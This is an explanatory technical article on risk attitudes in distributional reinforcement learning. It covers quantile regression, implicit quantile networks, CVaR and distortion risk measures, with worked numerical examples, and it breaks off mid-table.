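# Risk attitudes in distributional reinforcement learning: choosing actions from part of the return distribution

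## Returns, quantiles and how an agent learns them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn it reward. Most methods score an action by the average of its possible results. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution for each action, meaning which results are possible and how probable each one is. Two actions may have the same average even though one is safe and the other is a gamble, and an agent that knows both distributions can prefer either. The agent's risk attitude is the rule it uses to turn a distribution into a single score.

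### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, which describes its current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a numerical reward and the next state. Both may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

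The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of an episode, which is one run of the task:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

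The random variable Z(s, a) is the return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Its mean is the *action value* Q(s, a), and its *return distribution* gives the probabilities of the values it can take. If one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, both have an action value of 5, so a method that learns only action values cannot distinguish them.

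The spread in a return distribution comes from randomness in the task itself, including its rewards and transitions between states, and from any randomness in the policy. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), whose paper *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* moved return distributions to the centre of the field, warn against confusing this spread with the agent's ignorance of its environment. More experience reduces that ignorance, but the gamble between 0 and 10 has the same spread however well the agent knows it.

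### The quantile function

The cumulative distribution function F(z) is the probability that the return is z or less. For the gamble, F is 0 below z = 0, 0.5 from z = 0 up to z = 10, and 1 from z = 10 on. The *quantile function* F⁻¹ inverts F. It takes a *quantile fraction* τ, a number from 0 to 1 that marks a position from worst to best, and gives the return at that position. Formally, F⁻¹(τ) is the smallest z for which F(z) is at least τ. For the gamble, it is 0 for every τ up to 0.5 and 10 for every τ above 0.5.

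Now draw τ at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, and look up F⁻¹(τ). In the example this gives 0 half the time and 10 half the time, which is the return distribution again. The same holds for any distribution, and so the mean return is the average of the quantile function over the whole interval:

Q(s, a) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dτ

A gamble that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean return of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the average of its quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. An agent may also express a risk attitude by averaging over only part of that interval.

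### Quantile regression

The agent never sees a return distribution. It sees single outcomes and must estimate quantiles from them. Quantile regression, a technique more common in economics than in machine learning, does this with a lopsided penalty. Let u be the outcome minus the estimate. The loss is

ρ(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0 (the estimate was too low)

ρ(u) = (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0 (the estimate was too high)

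Take τ = 0.25 and the gamble between 0 and 10. Each unit by which the estimate is too high costs 0.75 and each unit by which it is too low costs 0.25, a ratio of three to one. For an estimate v between 0 and 10, the expected cost is

0.5 × 0.75v + 0.5 × 0.25(10 − v) = 1.25 + 0.25v

which is smallest at v = 0. An estimate below 0 is too low for both outcomes, and its cost rises again. So the best estimate is 0, the correct value of the quantile function at 0.25. At τ = 0.75 the same sum gives 10. At τ = 0.5 the cost is 2.5 for every v from 0 to 10, because any number in that gap splits the outcomes in half, and the definition of F⁻¹ settles the tie by taking the lowest.

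Raising the estimate slightly increases the loss at the rate 1 − τ for outcomes below it and reduces the loss at the rate τ for outcomes above it. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the outcomes lies below the estimate, which makes it the τ-quantile. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) swaps the two weights in the sentence that describes them, but the formula beneath that sentence is correct and agrees with the one given above.

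An agent can learn a quantile from single outcomes by making a small correction to its estimate after each one. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, derive this correction from the slope of the loss. With step size α, the estimate goes up by ατ after an outcome at or above it, and down by α(1 − τ) after an outcome below it. For example, if outcomes of 0 and 10 are equally likely and τ = 0.25, an estimate between them goes up by 0.25α half the time and down by 0.75α half the time, so it drifts towards 0. The size of each correction does not depend on the size of the error, so one extreme outcome cannot move the estimate far.

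### The distributional Bellman equation

Waiting for the end of an episode to see each return is slow. Reinforcement learning usually avoids the wait with a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of an action is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of what comes next. Bellemare and his co-authors drop the expectations and state the recursion for the random return itself. For a fixed policy π,

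Z(s, a) ≗ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′)

where S′ is the random next state, A′ is the action that π picks there, and ≗ means that the two sides have the same distribution. In words: the return from here is distributed like the immediate reward plus γ times the return from wherever the agent lands. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next return is 0 or 10, then the present return is 1 or 10. Discounting shrinks the distribution towards zero and the reward shifts it.

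When several next states are possible, the agent has to pool their return distributions, and intuition about quantiles can fail here. If the next state is equally likely to be one that always returns 0 or one that always returns 10, the pooled return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Averaging the two quantile functions would instead give 5 with certainty, which is wrong at almost every fraction. Quantile regression avoids this mistake because it treats returns from different next states as outcomes of one distribution.

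The right-hand side of the equation also defines an operator. It takes a guess at all the return distributions and produces a new guess. To find out whether repetition improves the guess, one needs a distance between distributions, and the Wasserstein distance measures the gap between their quantile functions:

W₁(U, V) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(τ) for U − F⁻¹(τ) for V| dτ

This version averages the gap over all fractions, while W∞ takes the largest gap at any fraction. Between the gamble and the certain 5, both distances are 5. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the operator for a fixed policy is a contraction. Applying it to any two guesses reduces the largest Wasserstein distance between them, over all states and actions, to at most γ times its previous value. In the example, a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9 turn the gamble into 1 or 10 and the certain 5 into 5.5. The distance falls from 5 to 4.5.

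The operator therefore leaves exactly one set of return distributions unchanged, the true one, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any start. At γ = 0.9, fifty repetitions cut the error to about half a percent of its initial size. The proof depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Total variation, for example, compares only how much probability two distributions place on the same values, so two certain returns of 0 and 10 are as far apart as possible, and they remain so however many times both are multiplied by γ. The proof also needs the policy to stay fixed; an operator that picks the best action at each step does not have the same convergence guarantee.

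A computer can store only finitely many quantiles, so convergence proofs must account for this approximation. Dabney and colleagues showed that the Bellman operator followed by a projection onto N equally weighted quantiles is still a contraction in W∞. Learning from samples is harder to analyse because the corrections have a fixed size whatever the error, and Rowland and colleagues point out that they do not approximate a contraction. They nevertheless proved that the method converges with probability 1 when it keeps a separate table entry for each state and quantile. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, later found that with m quantiles and T iterations the error in W∞ falls roughly as √(m/T), so twice as many quantiles need about twice as many iterations for the same accuracy. Their theorem assumes smooth reward distributions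 and a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state at each iteration. None of these guarantees extends to the neural networks used in practice.

### One training update of an implicit quantile network

Much work on risk attitudes builds on the implicit quantile network, or IQN. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, built it by modifying DQN, an agent whose neural network takes the screen of an Atari video game and outputs one action value per action. IQN takes a second input, the fraction τ, and outputs for each action an estimate of the return at that fraction, so one network represents the whole quantile function and the agent can query it at any τ.

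An update starts from one remembered transition, in which the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′.

1. **Embedding.** The agent draws N *prediction fractions* uniformly from 0 to 1. A single number is a poor input for a network, so IQN expands each τ into 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i = 0 to 63. A trained layer combines these into a vector as long as the vector of features that the network has extracted from the state, and sets negative entries to zero. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and passes the product through its last layers. The result is an estimate of the return of a in s at each prediction fraction.
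2. **Next action.** The agent draws K *action fractions*, averages the estimates for each action in s′ over them, and takes the action with the highest average.
3. **Targets.** It draws N′ *target fractions* and looks up the return of the chosen action in s′ at each. An older copy of the network supplies these figures, so that the targets do not shift with every update. Each one, multiplied by γ and added to r, is a target.
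4. **Pairwise errors.** It subtracts every prediction from every target, which gives N × N′ errors.
5. **Loss.** It applies a smoothed quantile loss to each error with the τ of the prediction, averages over the targets, sums over the predictions, and adjusts the weights of the network to reduce the total.

For example, suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the next state's returns at two target fractions are 0 and 10. The targets are then 1 and 10. The prediction fractions are 0.2 and 0.7.

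| Prediction fraction | Present estimate | Error against target 1 | Error against target 10 | Average push on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | −1 | +8 | (−0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.3 |
| 0.7 | 6 | −5 | +4 | (−0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = +0.2 |

The lower estimate falls towards 1 and the upper one rises towards 10, consistent with the quantile function of the two targets. Both rows use the same two targets, so the estimates diverge only because of the weights attached to τ.

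The smoothing in the last step is the Huber loss. It replaces the absolute error |u| with u²/2κ for errors no larger than a threshold κ, and stays linear beyond it. This removes the kink at zero, where the slope of the plain loss jumps. Dabney and colleagues tested both forms with fixed quantiles on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player. The median score was 211% with κ = 1 and 199% with the plain loss.

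Smoothing the loss also biases the estimates, which matters for anyone who relies on the low quantiles. As *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, only the plain loss yields exact quantiles. In the gamble between 0 and 10 at τ = 0.25, the plain loss gives an estimate of 0, while the smoothed loss gives 1/3 with κ = 1 and 2.5 with κ = 10. The bias pulls estimates of the low quantiles towards the middle of the distribution, and it grows with κ relative to the spread of returns. *GAINS* (2026), a method for robots that learn with human help, treats the usual κ = 1 as suited to frequent rewards of about unit size and sets κ according to the scale of its own rewards.

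Prediction fractions determine which quantiles the update trains, target fractions determine which of the possible next returns serve as targets, and action fractions affect only the choice of action. The agent draws the prediction and target fractions independently, which makes the errors within an update less correlated. Dabney and colleagues varied N and N′ from 1 to 64 on six Atari games. More prediction fractions sped up early learning markedly, while eight of each sufficed for most of the long-run benefit. Even with one of each, the agent ended at about three times DQN's score. This surprised them because such an update compares a single prediction with a single target, much as DQN does. They fixed K at 32 after an informal check found that changing it had little effect.

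### Fixed, drawn and learned fractions

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues introduced IQN's predecessor, QR-DQN, in 2017. An earlier distributional agent, C51, used a fixed grid of possible returns and learned the probability of each, so its designers had to know the range of returns in advance. QR-DQN instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, the network outputs N numbers, which estimate the quantiles at the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. With N = 200, as in the Atari experiments, the midpoints are 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.9975. QR-DQN needs no random draws, but its resolution is fixed, so an agent that chooses actions by the worst 1% of returns can use only two of the 200 numbers. IQN accepts any fraction, and its accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. When both agents chose actions by the mean, IQN's median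 score on the 57 games was 218%, compared with 193% for QR-DQN.

Sampling fractions at random adds noise. For the gamble between 0 and 10, an average over 32 independent draws has a standard deviation of about 0.9 around the true mean of 5. *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces FQF, a method that learns which fractions to use. FQF adds a small second network that proposes fractions for each state, and trains it to reduce the W₁ distance between the resulting staircase and the quantile function. To save computation, it uses the same fractions for predictions and targets. On 55 Atari games, FQF reached a median of 272%, against 218% for IQN, but trained about 20% more slowly. Yang and colleagues could not guarantee that the proposed fractions converge. They also saw learned quantile functions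 that fell where they should rise, giving a higher fraction a lower return. IQN can have the same problem, since nothing in its network forces the estimates into order.

Game scores are only indirect evidence about the learned distributions, because an agent may play better for other reasons. A more direct check exists only for a small task, a two-room grid world where each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction and wind otherwise pushes the agent north. The 2017 QR-DQN study estimated the true return distribution in this world from 1,000 complete runs of a fixed policy. The distribution learned by a table-based learner with 32 quantiles came steadily closer to this estimate in W₁ over 10,000 episodes.

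### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The method comes from QR-DQN, IQN and FQF, and the first two are still in regular use. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) train simulated vehicles with IQN's loss and its separate prediction and target fractions, and change only how the agent weighs the quantiles when it picks an action. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses two IQN critics, one for reward and one for cost. A critic is a network that estimates returns so that another network, the actor, can learn which actions to take. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) pairs a newer kind of actor with a critic that uses fixed quantiles, as QR-DQN does.

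The main new approach is flow matching, a technique from generative modelling that trains a network to transform random noise into samples from a desired distribution, here the distribution of returns. Quantile critics are still the standard for comparison. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a flow critic that clearly improves on an earlier one and, for a fixed policy, comes close to the accuracy of the classical designs. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most flow-based methods still use a critic that outputs a single action value. Researchers have hardly tested distributional flow critics in agents that learn while they act, where the return distribution changes throughout training.

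## Three risk attitudes as three sampling ranges

To express a risk attitude, an agent can average an action's quantile function F⁻¹ over only part of the interval from 0 to 1. That part is the *sampling range*. If the range runs from a to b, with 0 ≤ a < b ≤ 1, the score of an action is

score = 1/(b − a) · ∫ₐᵇ F⁻¹(τ) dτ

Dividing by the width of the range makes the score an average, in the same units as the returns. The agent scores every available action over the same range and takes the one with the highest score.

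Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, attach the three usual attitudes to three ranges:

| Attitude | Sampling range | Returns that enter the score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | [0, 0.25] | the worst quarter |
| Risk-neutral | [0, 1] | all of them |
| Risk-seeking | [0.75, 1] | the best quarter |

An IQN agent estimates the score by drawing its action fractions uniformly from the range and averaging the network's outputs at those fractions. It multiplies each uniform draw by 0.25 to sample the worst quarter. For the best quarter, it also adds 0.75 to the result. A QR-DQN agent with 200 fixed quantiles averages the lowest 50 for the worst quarter or the highest 50 for the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the network stays the same and only the fractions drawn at decision time differ.

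### Three actions, three choices

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions:

- A returns 4 for certain.
- B returns 0 or 10 with equal probability.
- C returns 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.

The quantile function of A is 4 everywhere. B is the gamble from the previous section, whose quantile function jumps at τ = 0.5, and C's jumps from 0 to 20 at τ = 0.8. The scores follow directly:

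| Attitude | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, [0, 0.25] | 4 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Risk-neutral, [0, 1] | 4 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Risk-seeking, [0.75, 1] | 4 | 10 | 16 | C |

The 16 is the average of C's quantile function over the best quarter, from 0.75 to 1. The return is 0 between 0.75 and 0.80 and 20 between 0.80 and 1, so the average is (0.05 × 0 + 0.20 × 20) / 0.25 = 16.

A and C have the same mean, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. A risk-averse agent prefers A, and a risk-seeking agent prefers C.

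Random draws only approximate these exact scores. DMIX, the algorithm for teams of agents that Oh and colleagues build on, draws eight fractions by default. Eight draws from the best quarter always give B a score of 10, but each draw for C gives 0 with probability 0.2, so C scores below B about 1% of the time and ties with it about 5% of the time.

### CVaR and the upper-tail mean

A range that starts at 0 and ends at α gives the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, at level α:

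CVaR at level α = 1/α · ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst α share of returns. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

Some papers define CVaR differently. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a study of risk in teams of agents, defines it as the expected return given that the return is no higher than the α-quantile. The two definitions agree when the distribution is continuous but can differ when single returns have positive probability. For B at α = 0.75, the α-quantile is 10 and no return exceeds 10, so the conditional definition gives the full mean of 5. The range average covers only the lowest three quarters of the probability, which includes half of the cases in which B returns 10, so it is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75, or about 3.3. *Diversification Preferences in the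 Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2015) gives the same caveat about the conditional formula for the upper tail. The range average is the safer definition for the many tasks that have a few distinct outcomes, such as winning or losing.

CVaR also differs from *value at risk*, which is the single quantile at α and does not reflect how bad the returns below it are. Let D be an action that returns 10 with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2. Its value at risk at level 0.25 is 10, because the −100 return covers only the lowest 0.2 of the distribution. Its CVaR at the same level is (0.2 × −100 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.25 = −78.

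The averse agent chooses the action whose worst quarter of returns has the highest average. Oh and colleagues describe this roughly as choosing the action with the best worst case, but the two rules can favor different actions. Suppose action E returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. Its worst quarter averages (0.01 × −20 + 0.24 × 10) / 0.25 = 8.8, so the averse agent prefers E to action A, which always returns 4. An agent that compared only worst cases would choose A because E can return −20.

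A range from a to 1 gives the *upper-tail mean*, the average of the best fraction 1 − a of returns. Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version "conditional value-not-at-risk". Their formula replaces each uniform draw τ with 1 − ητ, which yields fractions between 1 − η and 1, but their text gives the range as η to 1. Lowering η therefore makes the agent more risk-seeking under the formula and less so under the text. At η = 0.9, the formula averages the best 90% of returns, while the text's range averages the best 10%.

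### What risk aversion means exactly

Dabney and colleagues call a policy risk-sensitive if it depends on more than the mean of the outcomes, so the term covers any departure from risk neutrality. Economists have more precise definitions, and De Giorgi and Mahmoud set out the main ones.

A decision maker is *weakly risk-averse* if it never prefers a gamble to receiving the mean of that gamble for certain. It is *strongly risk-averse* if it never prefers a *mean-preserving spread*, which is a change that moves returns further apart and leaves their mean where it was. Formally, Y is a mean-preserving spread of X if the two have the same mean and, for every number c,

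∫ F(z) for X dz ≤ ∫ F(z) for Y dz, both taken over all z up to c

Each integral equals the average shortfall of the return below c, where the shortfall is zero if the return is at least c. So Y has the same mean as X and at least as large an average shortfall for every c. For example, B is a mean-preserving spread of a guaranteed return of 5. Any gamble is a mean-preserving spread of its own mean received with certainty, so strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion. A risk-seeking decision maker has the reverse preferences, and a risk-neutral one is indifferent between a return and any mean-preserving spread of it.

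One distribution can have a higher variance than another without being a spread of it. For example, C and an action that returns 6 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2 both have a mean of 4, but C has four times the variance (64 against 16). C is not a spread of the other action because it never returns less than 0, while the other action can return −4. The averse agent prefers C, despite its higher variance, because the worst quarter of its returns averages 0, compared with −2 for the other action.

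### Why the weights must never rise

Sampling ranges are one way to put weights on quantiles. To see which weights make an agent strongly risk-averse, take an action with N equally likely returns, sorted from worst to best as q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ q_N. Its score is

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_N q_N

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. With four returns, the averse range has weights 1, 0, 0, 0, the neutral range has 1/4 four times, and the seeking range has 0, 0, 0, 1.

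The simplest spread involves two equally likely events. *Risk-insurance parity* (2025), a paper on the theory of risk preferences, uses this kind of spread: the return falls by an amount δ in the worse event and rises by δ in the better one. The mean does not change. Suppose the worse return has rank i, the better one has rank j, and δ is small enough to keep all the returns in the same order. The score then changes by

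δ(w_j − w_i)

A strongly risk-averse agent never gains from a spread, so the resulting change in value cannot be positive. The weight at the better rank therefore cannot exceed the weight at the worse one. Since this holds for every pair of ranks, the weights must never increase from worst to best.

The condition is also sufficient. If δ is large, the falling return may drop past its neighbours to lower ranks, whose weights are at least as large, and the rising return may climb past its neighbours to higher ranks, whose weights are no larger. Throughout the move, the fall therefore lowers the score at least as much as the rise raises it. Every mean-preserving spread between two sets of N equally likely returns is a series of such moves, so no such spread can raise the score.

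Weak aversion is less demanding. Suppose three equally likely returns, q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₃, have weights 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The score minus the mean is (q₁ − q₂)/6, which is never positive, so the agent never prefers a gamble to its mean. But it still prefers some spreads, because the last weight is larger than the middle one. The returns 0, 6 and 6 score 3, and spreading the upper two to 3 and 9 raises the score to 3.5. De Giorgi and Mahmoud note that weak and strong aversion coincide in expected utility theory, where decision makers average a utility of each outcome, but not in theories that weight outcomes by rank.

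A sampling range from a to b has weight 1/(b − a) inside the range and 0 outside it. The weight rises at a unless a = 0, and it falls at b unless b = 1. So a range is risk-averse if it starts at 0, because its weight never rises, and risk-seeking if it ends at 1, because its weight never falls. Only the full interval meets both conditions, so it is the only neutral range.

An agent with a risk-averse sampling range can still be indifferent to some differences in spread. If the worst quarter of returns are all −4 and the rest are at least 0, changing half of that quarter to −8 and the other half to 0 leaves its average at −4. CVaR depends only on this average, so it can be the same for an evenly bad tail and one that contains much worse returns.

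### Ranges that start above 0 and end below 1

The range [0.25, 0.75] is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, because its weights rise at 0.25 and fall at 0.75. An agent that uses this range scores D at 10, although D's mean is −12, because the 20% chance of −100 lies entirely below 0.25. The agent would therefore choose D over the certain 4 of A, which no risk-averse agent should do. It also ignores C's 20% chance of 20, which lies entirely above 0.75, so it scores C at 0 even though C's mean is 4.

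Moving the start of the range closer to 0 reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the range [0.01, 1], the score leaves out any disaster with a probability of 1% or less, however severe. Every range that starts above 0 fails even the weak definition of risk aversion, because for any such range, some gamble scores above its mean. Oh and colleagues gradually shift the range while agents train on StarCraft battles, but they keep one end at 0 or 1 throughout.

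### Ties, and actions without risk

Two actions with the same returns in their worst quarter get the same averse score, however different their other returns are. B and C both score 0, although B has the higher mean. B also ties with an action that always returns 0, even though B never returns less than that action and returns 10 half the time, so a sensible agent should prefer B. Shen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the agent breaks ties by taking the action with the lowest index, in which case the choice depends on the order in which the actions are listed. Exact ties are rare in a trained network, but small errors in the estimates may then determine which of these actions the agent takes.

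Zhang and colleagues object to CVaR because quantiles outside the range "contribute nothing to the decision". A wider range helps here, because B scores more than the certain 0 at any α above 0.5. Another remedy is a weighting that falls smoothly but never reaches zero.

The choice of range makes no difference in two cases. If every action has a certain return, each action's score equals its return under any range, so all three attitudes lead to the same choice. The second case is when one action's quantile function is at or above another's at every fraction, as B's is compared with the certain 0. Averaging over any range then scores that action at least as high as the other, so all three attitudes rank the two the same way, apart from ties.

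### Why a quarter

The value 0.25 is a convention, and the definitions don't depend on it. Many other widths would give the same choices in the example with A, B and C. When the range runs from 0 to α, the agent picks A if α is below 5/6 and B if α is above it. When the range covers the best fraction w of returns, the agent picks C if w is below 0.4 and B if w is above it.

Dabney and colleagues tried an averse range of [0, 0.1] on Atari games, and Shen and colleagues used [0, 0.2] for some agents in a comparison. A lower level α makes rare disasters count more heavily. An outcome that occupies the worst 1% of the distribution gets 4% of the weight in the score at α = 0.25 and 20% at α = 0.05. The score of E, which has a 1% chance of −20, falls from 8.8 at α = 0.25 to exactly 4 at α = 0.05. Below α = 0.05, the averse agent prefers A.

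### When the numbers are costs

Everything so far assumes that higher numbers are better. Some agents instead learn a distribution of costs, such as the number of collisions in an episode, where the highest values are the worst outcomes. A risk-averse agent then uses the upper range and prefers actions with lower scores. The two conventions are equivalent because, if a cost is treated as a negative return, the average cost over [1 − α, 1] is minus the average return over [0, α]. The condition on the weights also reverses, so for costs they must never fall as τ increases.

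McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this convention. Their agents try to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the CVaR of cost below a limit. They average reward in the ordinary way, so they are neutral about reward and averse about cost. In one test, an agent crosses a maze by a short path or a long one. The long path costs 4 for certain. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the limit is 5. With a 10% chance of a guard, the scores are:

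| Range of cost quantiles | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], the mean | 3.8 | 4 |
| [0.75, 1], the worst quarter | 9.2 | 4 |
| [0.95, 1], the worst 5% | 20 | 4 |
| [0, 0.25], the best quarter | 2 | 4 |

Both paths stay within the limit when judged by the mean, and the short one earns more reward. Only the long path stays within the limit when judged by either upper range. If a programmer applies the averse range for returns to costs unchanged, as in the last row, the agent considers only the episodes without a guard, and the short path looks safer than the long one.

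McCarthy and colleagues use α for the size of the tail when they define CVaR, but for the start of the range in their formula for estimating it. They set α = 0.05 and say they aim to stay within the limit in 95% of episodes, which fits a tail of 5%. If α is instead the start of the range, the range is [0.05, 1], and the short path meets the limit because its average cost over that range is about 3.9.

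In McCarthy and colleagues' experiments, a risk-neutral agent settled on the short path in all ten training runs, whether the chance of a guard was 10% or 15%. An existing risk-averse method found the long path in only three of ten runs at 10% and six of ten at 15%. They attributed the failures to the agent underestimating the long path's return and so exploring it too little. Their own method, which explores more optimistically, found the long path in eight of ten runs at 10% and all ten at 15%.

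## From ranges to general weightings of the quantiles

A sampling range gives equal weight to every quantile inside it and none to the others. An agent can also let the weight change gradually between the worst return and the best. Let φ(u) be the weight at quantile fraction u, never negative and adding up to 1 over the whole interval. The score is then

score = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du

The *distortion function* g(u) is the total weight on the worst fraction u of returns. It starts at 0, never falls and ends at 1. For a range from a to b, g stays at 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, and stays there.

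Action B returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent puts weight g(0.5) on 0 and the rest on 10, so B scores 10 × (1 − g(0.5)). In general, the agent replaces every cumulative probability F(z) with g(F(z)) and takes the ordinary mean of the altered distribution. This score is called a *distortion risk measure*. Since φ is the slope of g, g is concave when φ never rises from lower to higher quantiles. The agent is therefore risk-averse when g is concave and risk-seeking when it is convex.

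If one action's quantile function is at or above another's at every quantile level, that action scores at least as high under every g, just as it does under every range. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) prove the converse in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that if every distortion risk measure scores one return at least as high as another, the first return's quantile function is at or above the second's at every level.

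### Bending outcomes or bending probabilities

Distortion is the newer of two ways to describe a risk attitude. The older one, expected utility theory, passes each return through a utility function U and averages the results using the original probabilities, so the score is ∫₀¹ U(F⁻¹(τ)) dτ. A concave U makes the agent risk-averse, because each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before. In 1987, the economist Menahem Yaari proposed the *dual theory*, which instead transforms the probabilities and leaves the outcomes unchanged.

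*The Dual Theory*, a page in EconPort's economics handbook, lists the theory's axioms. Expected utility shares four of them: only the distribution of returns matters; the agent can rank all distributions consistently; tiny changes to a distribution do not overturn a strict preference; and raising the probability of exceeding each level never makes a distribution worse. The theories differ in a fifth axiom, called independence. In both versions, the agent prefers return X to return Y, and each is then mixed with a third return W.

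- In expected utility, the mixing is by chance. The agent gets X with probability p and W otherwise, or Y with probability p and W otherwise. It must prefer the mixture that contains X.
- In the dual theory, the mixing is by amount. The agent gets pX + (1 − p)W or pY + (1 − p)W, and must again prefer the one that contains X.

*Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996), a paper on insurance pricing, restricts the second version to *comonotonic* returns, meaning that all three are increasing functions of the same random quantity. Such returns rise and fall together, so none of them can hedge another. Without the restriction, W might cancel Y's losses but not X's, which would give an agent good reason to change its preference.

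An agent that averages its worst quarter of returns violates the first version. It prefers A, which always returns 4, to B, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability and so scores 0. Suppose it faces this choice only with probability 0.2 and otherwise receives 20. With A, the worst quarter contains 0.2 of probability at 4 and 0.05 at 20, for a score of 7.2. With B, it contains 0.1 at 0, 0.1 at 10 and 0.05 at 20, for a score of 8. The agent therefore prefers B before it knows whether it will have to choose, but switches to A once it has to. An expected-utility agent cannot reverse its preference like this, because the 80% chance of 20 adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options. Random transitions between states mix returns in the same way, which causes problems when an agent applies a distortion at every step.

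An agent with the utility √z breaks the second version. It prefers A to B, since √4 = 2 and the average of √0 and √10 is about 1.6. Averaging each return with a certain 200 changes A to 102 and B to 100 or 105. The expected utilities are then 10.100 for A and 10.123 for B, so the agent switches to B. Its risk aversion depends on how much it already has. A distortion risk measure doesn't cause this reversal, because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score, and multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number. This is convenient when the units of reward are arbitrary, but it also means that the agent is equally cautious whether the stakes are small or large.

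Wang distinguishes two kinds of risk aversion, one an attitude to wealth and the other an attitude to probability. An insurer whose possible losses are small relative to its capital shows only the attitude to probability, but may start to show the attitude to wealth as well when those losses grow large.

The reversals above show that an agent can't simply swap a utility function for a distortion function, although Dabney and colleagues call the two approaches "fundamentally equivalent" and describe the functions as inverses of each other. Only an agent that ranks returns by their mean satisfies both independence axioms.

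### Sampling maps and their inverses

IQN applies a distortion by passing each uniform draw τ through a *sampling map* β and looking up the quantile at β(τ). For example, β(τ) = 0.25τ restricts the draws to the worst quarter of the return distribution.

To find the distortion function that belongs to a map, suppose that β increases continuously from 0 to 1. The quantile at β(τ) is at most z exactly when β(τ) ≤ F(z), which is the same as τ ≤ β⁻¹(F(z)). Because τ is uniform, the probability of this event is the right-hand side itself:

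P(F⁻¹(β(τ)) ≤ z) = β⁻¹(F(z))

Drawing τ uniformly and reading the quantile at β(τ) is therefore the same as distorting the cumulative distribution by g = β⁻¹. If the maximum of β is below 1, g equals 1 above that maximum. For example, β(τ) = 0.25τ gives g(u) = 4u up to u = 0.25 and 1 after that, which is the distortion for CVaR.

The inversion also turns convex curves into concave ones, and vice versa. A convex map that starts at 0 has a concave inverse, so the map is risk-averse and moves draws towards the low quantiles. A concave map that ends at 1 is risk-seeking and moves draws towards the high quantiles.

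Dabney and colleagues use the symbol β for both the sampling map and the distortion function. They define the score as the average of F⁻¹(β(τ)), where β is the sampling map, and then equate it with ∫F⁻¹(τ) dβ(τ), where β is the distortion function. The two expressions agree for every distribution only if β(τ) = τ. For example, action A always returns 4, but with β(τ) = 0.25τ it scores 4 under the first expression and 1 under the second. They also associate concave functions with risk aversion. This is correct for the distortion function g, but their risk-averse versions of the Wang and power formulas are convex because they are sampling maps. Later, Zhang and colleagues also call β a distortion function but use it as a sampling map.

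### The formulas used with IQN

Dabney and colleagues give five rules. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and k is 1 + |η|. The power rule is risk-averse when η is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive.

| Rule | Sampling map β(τ) | Distortion function g(u) |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR(η) | ητ | u/η, but at most 1 |
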